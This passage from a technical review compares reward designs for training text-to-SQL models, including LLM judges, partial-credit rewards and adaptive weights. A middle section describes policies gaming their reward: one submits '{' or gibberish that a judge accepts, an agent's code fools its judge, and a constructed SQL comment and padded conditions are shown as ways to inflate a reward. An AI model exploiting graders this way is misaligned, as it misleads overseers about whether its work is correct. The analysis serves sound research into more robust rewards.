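A judge could also correct execution match when it rejects a correct query or accepts a wrong one. In the BIRD question about tweets with over 1,000 likes, the gold query uses a threshold of 10. A policy that writes 1,000 gets no credit from execution match, but a judge could give it some. A judge could also mark down a query whose result matches only by luck, such as one that counts orders when the question asks for customers. Whether it does either depends on what input it receives and when the training program calls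 it.

### The judge in Reasoning-SQL

Pourreza and colleagues call their judge only when a query fails execution match. The prompt contains the question, the evidence note, the gold query and the generated query, but not the schema or either query's result. The judge returns a single number from 0.0 to 2.0. The judge's term in the reward has a weight of 2, compared with 3 for execution match and 1 for each of the other terms.

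This judge can't penalize a lucky query because it never receives one. It is also poorly suited to crediting a sound query when the gold query is wrong, because its instructions are to compare the two and treat the gold query as the ground truth. In the tweets example, a judge following these instructions would probably deduct points for writing 1,000.

The prompt also lists 12 rules, some about style. One is a preference for joins over nested SELECT statements, so a correct query with a nested SELECT could lose points. Other rules require the judge to consult column descriptions and statistics that the prompt doesn't include.

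Because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, noise in the judge's scores can determine an update. Pourreza and colleagues sample six rollouts per question. If all six are wrong and score the same on the other reward terms, but the judge gives five of them 1.0 and the sixth 1.1, the update reinforces the sixth as strongly as if it were the only correct query in the group. Adding the judge to the other terms raised accuracy on BIRD only slightly, from 63.75% to 64.01%, or about four questions.

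### An "execution" reward that runs no query

*Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* uses OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge in two ways. For the first, o3-mini receives the schema, the gold query and the generated queries, and counts how many elements of each generated query would have to change. If it counts $x$ changes, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{x+1}.$$

The paper calls this an execution-based reward, but it is a language model's estimate of how far apart two texts are. (An appendix mentions computing rewards with SQLite, but the method and the prompt describe only the count.)

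For the question "How many customers placed an order in 2023?", a query with the wrong year, 2022, needs one change and earns 0.5. The correct rewrite with GROUP BY needs roughly ten changes to match the gold query, so it would earn about 0.09. A lenient judge might count zero changes for the rewrite, because the prompt first defines the count as the changes needed to make the query correct, and only later as the changes needed to turn one text into the other.

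For the second reward, o3-mini grades each query on a scale from "Very bad" to "Excellent". "Good" is for a query with a grammar mistake, and it ranks above "Above average", which is for a query that gets a logical step wrong. A query that doesn't run can therefore outrank one that does, whereas a syntax reward would favor the one that runs. "Very bad" includes queries that differ significantly from the gold query, which could again penalize a correct query that is written differently.

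The researchers trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO and compared the best single reward, the best pair and all four of their rewards. The table shows scores on BIRD:

| Reward | LLaMA-based model (%) | Qwen model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning only) | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| Text overlap | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Text overlap and grades | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| Those two, edit count and clause overlap | 8.0 | 15.5 |

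Adding the grades helped both models slightly. Adding the edit count and the clause overlap together helped only the Qwen model, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Only the full set of rewards raised the Qwen model above the 11.9% it scored before any fine-tuning.

A more serious problem is that o3-mini also graded the test. The researchers lacked some of the databases, so they had o3-mini estimate whether each query was correct. If a policy had learned to write queries that o3-mini overrates, both its reward and its test score would have risen. The Qwen model's gain of 4.7 points from the last two rewards could therefore come from better SQL, from queries that o3-mini overrates, or from both.

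### How reliable are judges on SQL?

Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, checked a judge that a company was already using to approve question-query pairs. It received the schema, the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result, but no gold query. Two of the researchers labelled 234 pairs, mostly ones the judge had flagged, and another 200 chosen at random. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when a judge agrees with the human labels no more than chance would predict and 1 when agreement is perfect:

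| Judge | Mostly flagged pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (in use) | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

On the mostly flagged pairs, GPT-4o-mini rejected 77.1% of the queries that the humans accepted. It usually treated only A to D as valid in a column of income grades and rejected the query for not excluding other values, such as "E" or "z". Hiding the result rows cut these rejections to 7%, but the judge then accepted 60% of the bad queries, up from 14%. GPT-5.4-mini also leaned towards acceptance and passed 35.7% of the bad queries. Accepting bad queries is probably the more dangerous error in a reward, since it reinforces SQL that only looks right.

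The stronger judges did much better, and they could also detect faulty gold queries. On 106 questions from BIRD's financial database, Qwen3.6-27B flagged 85% of the 27 gold queries that the researchers judged to be wrong. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers inspected only queries that at least one judge had flagged, which left out any errors that every judge missed.

Adding a second judge helps only if that judge is reliable. Combining GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.4-mini, so that a query failed only if both rejected it, lowered kappa from 0.63 to 0.57. Three stronger judges all agreed on 89.7% of pairs, and kappa on those pairs was 0.79. A training program could discard scores when the three disagree, but this would require three times as many calls.

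The number of calls to the language model matters because training needs so many scores. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues estimate that 400,000 rewards would take 5.5 hours with execution match alone and 64 hours with a full set of checks that includes a language model. These figures appear to assume that the calls run one after another, and running them in parallel would save time but not money. The cost also depends heavily on the choice of judge. Liu and colleagues estimate that a call to their self-hosted Qwen model costs about 1/300 as much as a call to Opus.

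### Policies that learned to fool a judge

No known text-to-SQL study documents a policy that exploited its judge, but policies have done so in other tasks. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, describes an agent trained with a reward that relied partly on a language-model judge. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, and the judge wrongly passed them. Adding a general check on style stopped this.

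SQL has a similar opening, because a database ignores comments but a judge reads them. A policy could add

`-- Equivalent to the reference query`

to a wrong query without changing its result. Removing comments before judging would prevent this, although column aliases and text values can also carry a message. This is a constructed example, and nobody has reported a policy that learned it.

The clearest learned hack is from mathematics. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and compared three ways of checking its answers:

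| Check | Best average accuracy (%) | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | No |
| Rules, then a general 1.5-billion-parameter judge | 57.3 | No |
| Rules, then the same judge fine-tuned to check answers | 55.6 | Yes |

The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the general one on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 training steps, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's rewards for the same policy's answers fell. The policy had learned to submit a single "{" or long strings of gibberish, which the judge accepted. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that it will stay accurate once a policy is trained on its rewards.

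Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested when policies learn to exploit a judge. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics against seven judges. Because the model almost never produced known exploits on its own, they first added 14 kinds of exploit to its fine-tuning data. Policies then exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. In three runs without the added exploits, no policy exploited the judge.

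They could predict which exploit a policy would learn first from a quantity they call exposure. If a training step has $N$ answers, the policy produces an exploit with probability $p$, and the judge accepts it with probability $a$, then

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a.$$

The exploit with the highest exposure came first in all 12 runs, while the one the judge accepted most often came first in only six. On a hard problem, the exploit is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO gives it a large advantage.

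Judges in text-to-SQL may be more at risk from ordinary mistakes than from tricks such as submitting only "{". A SQL policy rarely submits a lone symbol, but it often writes queries with the right tables and a wrong filter. If a judge accepts even a small share of these queries, the policy could often be rewarded for wrong answers. Training would reinforce them only if the judge scored them above the other queries in the group, which is most likely on hard questions, where no rollout is correct.

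Judges do make this kind of mistake in other fields, and policies learn to exploit it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly accepted criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The equivalent in SQL would be accepting a query that applies only one of two required filters.

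### Fewer calls, or rules instead

Designers can call a judge less often by using it only when execution match fails, as Pourreza and colleagues do. This doesn't prevent exploitation, because a wrong query still reaches the judge unless it happens to return the right result. Huang and colleagues used the same arrangement in the run that their policy exploited. Giving the judge less weight than execution match helps when the group contains a correct query, but not when every query is wrong.

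The opposite arrangement is to call the judge only on queries that match, and to let it lower the reward but never raise it:

| Query | Judge called on failures | Judge called on matches |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, but the gold query is wrong | May gain credit | Gets nothing |
| Lucky | Keeps full reward | May lose credit |
| Wrong result, but fools the judge | Gains credit | Gets nothing |

When the judge can only lower the execution-match reward, a policy that fools it gets no more reward than execution match alone would give. But a noisy judge may also lower the reward for correct queries. Zhu, Choi and colleagues use an equivalence verifier instead of a judge in this role, and add rule-based penalties for missing reasoning blocks.

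A judge is also safer if it checks the training data rather than the policy's output, because the policy can't influence its decisions. Pourreza and colleagues removed 1,402 of BIRD's 9,428 training items because both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o labeled them incorrect. That was only 15% of the items, however, and experts later found errors in 61% of a random sample.

The type of judge matters too. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy against xVerify, a model that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. But xVerify checks short mathematical answers, and judging a long SQL query may require more reasoning.

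Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues prefer rules to a language-model judge. They estimate that nine database checks, such as one for conditions that match no rows, detect 45.5–59.6% of the semantic errors in their four prompted systems and take about 30 milliseconds per query. Five checks that use a language model detect 19.2–29.6% and take about 500 milliseconds. The database checks can't tell whether a query follows an evidence note, so a judge may still be useful for that.

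Rules can have loopholes of their own. One of the proposed rewards is the share of a query's conditions that match at least one row. A query on Orders with the mistyped condition `year = 2032` scores 0. If the policy adds

`AND amount > 0 AND order_id > 0 AND customer_id > 0`

the score rises to 0.75, although the result is still empty. Paying only when every condition matches some row would close this loophole. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues haven't trained a language model with these rewards, so there is no evidence yet on whether a policy would find it.

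## Which reward mixes held up when they were compared?

No mix of reward terms has consistently scored best. When researchers changed only the reward, BIRD scores usually moved by less than four points, and the ranking of the rewards depended on model size and on how the training code scaled advantages. Seriously flawed rewards caused larger changes, such as the uncoupled schema credit that lowered accuracy by about 8 points. Published systems differ by more than four points, but they also differ in starting model, data and prompt.

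### Three rewards in nine settings

The largest controlled comparison is in *Think2SQL*. Papicchio and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on BIRD's training questions, sampling 16 rollouts per question, and compared three rewards. The sparse reward is execution match, apparently with a small format term. The dense and gated rewards are the two partial-credit versions described earlier. The gated reward is at least 0.1 for any well-formed query that runs, and the dense reward has a small format term instead of this minimum.

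They combined each reward with three ways of computing advantages. Group scaling is standard GRPO. Batch scaling, as usually defined, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group. The third method doesn't divide at all, like Dr. GRPO. The table gives accuracy on BIRD's development set under refined EX:

| Model | Scaling | Sparse (%) | Dense (%) | Gated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
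| 4B (49.0 untrained) | Group | 54.5 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
| | Batch | 58.2 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| | None | 57.2 | 58.0 | 56.2 |
| 8B (52.0 untrained) | Group | 55.5 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| | Batch | 58.8 | 56.0 | 56.8 |
| | None | 57.0 | 55.3 | 55.2 |
| 14B (55.2 untrained) | Group | 61.1 | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| | Batch | 61.4 | 61.5 | 61.0 |
| | None | 60.9 | 59.4 | 59.9 |

The sparse reward scores highest in four of the nine rows, the dense reward in three and the gated reward in two. All 27 trained models beat their untrained versions by 3.2 to 10.6 points.

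In the published abstract, Papicchio and colleagues conclude that small models need dense rewards while large models do well on sparse ones. The claim about small models rests mostly on the top row, where the gated reward beats the sparse one by 5.1 points. With batch scaling or no scaling, the sparse reward did slightly better than the gated one even at 4B. Averages over the three scaling methods show a small trend in the direction they describe, with the gated reward leading the sparse one by 1.2 points at 4B but trailing it by 0.5 at 8B and 1.2 at 14B.

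It could also be noise. Each figure appears to come from one training run, and the paper's margins of error cover only repeated answers from the same trained model. Repeating every run would take a lot of compute, since a single run of the 4B model took about 20 hours on eight H100 processors. But Rai and colleagues found that changing the random seed could reverse the order of two rewards, and some results here look just as erratic. On EHRSQL, a benchmark of medical records, the gated reward gave the 8B model the highest score of the three rewards under group scaling (38.5%) and the lowest under batch scaling (29.5%).

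A safer conclusion is that larger models were less sensitive to these choices. The gap between the best and worst of the nine versions was 5.1 points at 4B, 3.6 at 8B and 2.7 at 14B.

The advice on scaling for large models is less well supported. The paper recommends sparse rewards with batch scaling at 14B, but the scores it lists for its recommended 14B model almost exactly match those of the group-scaled version on all six benchmarks, so one of the two may be mislabelled. This matters little on BIRD, where the two versions are only 0.3 points apart.

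### Why might a small model need a denser reward?

Papicchio and colleagues argue that with sparse rewards, a small model produces too many groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. A larger model should have fewer questions on which every rollout fails, so it should need partial credit less.

This is probably part of the answer, but it doesn't explain all the results in the table. A group with identical rewards produces no update whether or not the code divides by the standard deviation, yet the 4B model trained with the sparse reward scored 2.7 points higher without the division. The untrained 4B and 14B models are also only about six points apart on BIRD, so the smaller model can't have had vastly more questions it had no chance of answering.

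Another possibility is that group scaling magnifies the format term, as it does other small bonuses. In a group of 16 wrong answers, one missing tag would then count as heavily as one wrong answer among 15 right ones. The gated reward mostly avoids this problem, and the researchers partly credit its success at 4B to the removal of formatting noise. But the dense reward also has a format term, and at 8B it did best under group scaling. These results come from single runs, so they can't show which explanation is right.

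It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from partial credit for results. The same study trained the 4B model with two rewards from other systems, again with group scaling. One is the tiered reward of Yao and colleagues, with its 0.1 for a wrong query that runs. The other is SQL-R1's, with its terms for syntax, format and length. The last column averages six benchmarks, weighted by size:

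| Reward (4B model) | BIRD (%) | Six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 54.5 | 64.5 |
| Tiered | 56.3 | 67.7 |
| SQL-R1 | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| Dense | 55.8 | 68.5 |
| Gated | 59.6 | 68.7 |

The tiered reward gives no credit for partly correct results, yet it averages 3.2 points above the sparse reward, compared with 4.2 for the gated reward. Rewarding queries just for running may therefore provide most of the average gain. On BIRD it accounts for a smaller share, 1.8 of 5.1 points. Of the two partial-credit rewards, only the gated one beat the two earlier rewards on BIRD. The dense one scored below both, although Papicchio and colleagues write that it beat them too.

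They suspect that the gated reward's minimum value encouraged shortcuts at 14B, but the evidence is mainly one run, with group scaling, in which the gated reward was 2.5 points behind the dense one. It was 0.5 points behind with batch scaling and 0.5 points ahead without scaling.

In a 2025 version of the study, which used Qwen2.5-Coder models, Papicchio and colleagues found that combining execution match with the partial-credit score worked worse than using either alone, though they give no figures. They reasoned that a correct query already earns full marks on both terms, so combining them adds nothing for correct queries and dilutes the partial credit for wrong ones.

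The mode the model started in mattered more than any of these rewards. Qwen3 has a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers. When the researchers trained the 4B model in this mode, with the gated reward and group scaling, its score on BIRD fell from 52.0% to 49.2%, compared with 59.6% after training in the ordinary mode. They suggest that the model's established style of reasoning left it less room to explore. The training code also ignored any answer cut off at 4,096 tokens, which may have hurt the thinking mode because it writes more.

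### Adding one term at a time

*Reasoning-SQL* has the clearest test of a reward with many terms. Pourreza and colleagues gave execution match a weight of 3, the judge 2 and each other term 1, intending that no wrong query would earn more than a correct one.

For the question about customers who ordered in 2023, the weights work as intended, because the correct query scores higher than the one with the wrong year. The query with the wrong year gets 1 for syntax, 1 for schema, 0.83 for wording and 1 for format, for a total of 3.83. If the judge's term adds at most 2 points, that total rises to at most 5.83. The correct rewrite with GROUP BY gets 3 for its result, 1 for syntax, 1 for schema, 0.45 for wording and 1 for format, for a total of 6.45.

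But the guarantee isn't absolute. Execution match is worth only one point more than a perfect score from the judge. A correct query could therefore lose to a wrong one that fools the judge, if its schema and wording scores together are more than one point lower. This could happen when a correct query reaches the answer through different tables from the gold query. (The calculation assumes that correct queries get nothing from the judge, which is called only on failures.)

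To see what each term contributed, Pourreza and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B several times and added the terms in order:

| Reward | BIRD (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 58.73 | |
| Execution match | 62.32 | +3.59 |
| Plus syntax | 62.84 | +0.52 |
| Plus schema overlap | 63.10 | +0.26 |
| Plus wording | 63.75 | +0.65 |
| Plus judge | 64.01 | +0.26 |

Execution match accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. The other four reward terms together add 1.69 points, or about 26 questions out of 1,534, and no single one adds more than ten questions. If each result comes from one training run, none of these four gains can be distinguished from chance.

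The steady rise is better evidence than any one step. If the extra terms had no effect, five runs would finish in this order only once in 120 tries. So the terms probably helped a little together, unless the researchers chose the order after seeing the results. The models also rank in this order when they receive exactly the tables and columns they need (68.90% to 70.66%), but they weren't retrained for this test, so it doesn't rule out luck in training.

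Each reward term improved what it measures. The wording term, for example, raised the overlap with the gold query's wording by 3.92 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.65 points. With this term, the policy evidently learned mostly to phrase queries the way BIRD's annotators do.

A model trained with all the terms but told to write only the query, without reasoning first, scored 62.25%. Leaving out the reasoning lowered the score as much as leaving out all four extra terms. A version trained on the judge's score alone reached 63.75%, the same as execution match with three extra terms. The judge compares each query with the gold query, so its score carries much of the same information as the schema and wording terms.

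The full mix helped small models most, raising the 3B model by 13.5 points, the 7B by 5.3 and the 14B by 2.2. The study did not train a 3B or 14B model on execution match alone, so these gains are only weak evidence that small models need denser rewards. The 3B model also had far more room to improve, since it started at 45.2%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it by 10.7 points.

### The case for a simple reward

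Yao and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that elaborate rewards encourage reward hacking and brittle behaviour, and that a reward based on execution is enough. Their reward is the tiered one described above, although the abstract makes it sound binary by describing it as based "solely on execution correctness".

The paper doesn't ablate the reward or compare the tiered version with a strictly binary one. Besides the "lazy" behaviour mentioned earlier, it reports only that other reward designs brought no significant improvement. The main evidence for a simple reward comes from comparisons with other groups' systems.

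To compare their simpler reward with the one in *Reasoning-SQL*, Yao and colleagues retrained the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on BIRD alone. Their model scored 66.49%, while the trained 14B model in *Reasoning-SQL* scored 65.31%, a gap of about 1.2 points, or 18 questions. Yao and colleagues mistakenly list the *Reasoning-SQL* score as 64.21%, which that paper reports for an untrained model given three worked examples in its prompt.

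On Spider, the simple reward appears to lead by a much wider margin, 87.2% against 81.4%. Most of that lead existed before training:

| Benchmark | Complex reward, before and after (%) | Simple reward, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 63.1 → 65.3 | 61.5 → 66.5 |
| Spider | 79.4 → 81.4 | 86.6 → 87.2 |
| Spider-DK | 71.4 → 73.0 | 73.6 → 75.1 |

The same untrained model scores 7.2 points higher on Spider in one paper than in the other, presumably because of the prompt and because Pourreza and colleagues first had another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, narrow down each schema. The simple reward improved scores more on BIRD, the complex one improved them more on Spider, and the two tied on Spider-DK, a version of Spider whose questions require some outside knowledge. The two groups also filtered their training questions differently, so even the BIRD result doesn't isolate the effect of the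 reward.

The comparison with SQL-R1 gave a similar result. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the starting model and a majority vote over eight answers, the simple reward scored 64.8% on BIRD and SQL-R1 scored 63.1%. With OmniSQL-7B, a model that others had already fine-tuned for SQL, the scores were 69.4% and 66.6%. On Spider, the simple reward was one point ahead with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 0.1 points behind with OmniSQL-7B.

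However, the two systems used different training questions. Papicchio and colleagues trained their 4B model with each reward on the same data. The model trained with SQL-R1's reward scored 0.7 points higher on BIRD and 0.8 points lower on the six-benchmark average. This suggests that one system's lead over the other came mostly from something other than the reward.

Yao and colleagues also report how much other choices mattered, apparently with the reward held fixed:

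| Change | BIRD before (%) | BIRD after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add filtered synthetic questions (14B) | 64.9 | 66.5 |
| Use GRPO instead of an older algorithm, PPO (32B) | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Generate rollouts from the current policy throughout (32B) | 64.9 | 66.6 |
| Start from OmniSQL instead of Qwen2.5-Coder (32B) | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| Use OmniSQL's own prompt format (32B) | 67.9 | 70.5 |

Changing the prompt added 2.6 points, more than the four extra reward terms in *Reasoning-SQL* combined. Data quality can matter even more. ReViSQL gained about 17 points from corrected training questions.

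These results support the weaker claim that a simple reward is enough for strong performance when the starting model is good. With the tiered reward, OmniSQL improved by 5.0 points at 7B, 5.9 at 14B and 6.0 at 32B. The gain didn't shrink with size, which fits the finding that large models do well without partial credit. But all three models had already been extensively fine-tuned, so the results don't show that a weak model could perform well with such a simple reward.

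### Letting the weights adjust themselves

A designer who wants several terms has to decide how much each is worth. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, avoid fixing these weights in advance. (This is a different team from the one behind DualSQL.) Only a correct result counts as the goal. The other terms become constraints, conditions that at least 95% of outputs must meet:

- The output has the required format.
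- The query runs.
- The response is longer than a set minimum.
- The final answer takes up between 25% and 75% of the response.
- The SQL takes up at least a quarter of the answer.

Let $c_i$ be 1 if an output meets condition $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reward at any moment is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + \sum_i \lambda_i \,(c_i - 0.95),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the current weight of that condition. After each update to the policy, the training program also updates the weights:

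$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i - \eta\,(\bar c_i - 0.95)\big).$$

Here $\bar c_i$ is the share of outputs that meet the condition, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and only 85% of queries run, the weight for running rises by 0.01. If 99% run, it falls by 0.004. The weight can fall to zero, so the policy is rewarded for runnable queries only while too many fail to run.

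This is a sensible defence against a policy that keeps collecting easy points after it has learned the easy skill, but it can fail with GRPO. When every rollout in a group is wrong and they differ in only one condition, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the weight, as it did for the fixed bonuses earlier. Shrinking the weight then makes no difference until it reaches exactly zero. Leaving out the division would fix this.

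Adjusting the weights also can't fix a badly chosen condition. Hypothetically, a policy could meet the minimum length by adding filler to its reasoning, though the paper doesn't report this happening. The condition doesn't reward length beyond the minimum, so the filler would at least stop growing there.

In fact, the paper reports no hacking at all. It gives reward hacking as the reason for the method but doesn't show a policy that exploited fixed weights. It also doesn't train a model with the same five conditions at fixed weights, which would be the natural comparison. The closest substitute is SQL-R1, whose hand-weighted reward covers similar ground. The researchers list both SQL-R1's published scores and their own attempt to reproduce them:

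| Test | SQL-R1, published (%) | SQL-R1, reproduced (%) | *ConstrainedSQL* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, 3B | 54.6 | 51.3 | 55.0 |
| Spider test, 3B | 78.9 | 79.7 | 81.3 |
| BIRD, 7B | 63.1 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| Spider test, 7B | 86.1 | 83.2 | 86.7 |

Adjusting the weights gave scores 1.0 to 3.7 points higher than the reproduced ones, and between 1.2 points lower and 2.4 points higher than the published ones. Yao and colleagues report that the published 7B scores used a majority vote over eight answers, which may explain why the reproduced scores were lower. The reproduced scores are the fairer baseline if both models in that comparison answered only once. Even then, the gain may not come from adjusting the weights, because the two rewards also define their length terms differently.

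The method's clearest advantage is convenience. It matched a hand-tuned reward on 5,000 synthetic training questions, and the designer only had to choose a target for each condition. A target of 95% is easier to set than a weight because its meaning is obvious.

### Why leaderboard scores can't rank rewards

It is tempting to skip these small comparisons and look at which systems score highest. Here are five models of similar size on BIRD's development set:

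| System | Size | Starting model, data and other help | Reward terms besides a correct result | EX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ConstrainedSQL* | 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder; 5,000 synthetic questions | Format, running, three on length | 61.9 |
| *Reasoning-SQL* | 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder; 8,026 BIRD questions; Gemini narrows the schema | Judge, syntax, schema, wording, format | 64.0 |
| SQL-R1 | 7B | OmniSQL; 5,000 questions; majority vote of eight | Syntax, format, length | 66.6 |
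| *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* | 7B | OmniSQL; BIRD, Spider and synthetic questions | Running | 68.9 |
| DualSQL | 8B | Separate schema linking; runs SQL before answering | Tool use if correct, format, length | 71.1 |

In the first four rows, accuracy rises as the number of extra terms falls from five to one. Differences between the starting models explain much of this pattern, so it doesn't prove that simple rewards work better. OmniSQL-7B scored 63.9% before any reinforcement learning, about the same as the *Reasoning-SQL* model after it.

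Ranking the systems by improvement instead gives a different order. The five-term mix in *Reasoning-SQL* raised its starting model by 5.3 points, from 58.7%. The single extra term in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* raised OmniSQL by 5.0 points, and SQL-R1 raised the same model by 2.7 points, even with a majority vote. This ranking isn't fair either, because a model that starts lower has more room to improve.

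Starting scores aren't comparable across papers. Pourreza and colleagues report 58.7% for untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with a narrowed schema, while Yao and colleagues report 50.9% and Papicchio and colleagues 43.6% under refined EX. SQL-R1's 7B model has at least four published scores on the same questions, 58.8%, 60.9%, 63.1% and 66.6%. These scores differ in the starting model, the number of answers sampled, the comparator and who did the training. Their 7.8-point spread is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the 27 models in *Think2SQL* at any one size.

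DualSQL's position at the bottom of the table has a similar problem. Its tool for running SQL added 2.5 points of EX, and without it DualSQL would be about level with *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*. More complex systems score higher still. Dave and colleagues give Agentar-Scale-SQL's 81.67% as the best published result on BIRD's separate test set.

Yao and colleagues trained OmniSQL-7B once on BIRD alone and once on BIRD, Spider and synthetic questions. The two versions scored 67.6% and 67.7% on BIRD, but the second averaged 1.4 points higher across six benchmarks. A comparison of rewards that used only BIRD could also miss a difference of that size.

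Like the reward, execution accuracy doesn't detect errors such as missing DISTINCTs and faulty gold queries. Most of the differences between rewards in the controlled comparisons are smaller than the score changes Jin and colleagues found when they corrected some of BIRD's questions, so a lead of a point or two on BIRD might disappear after such corrections.
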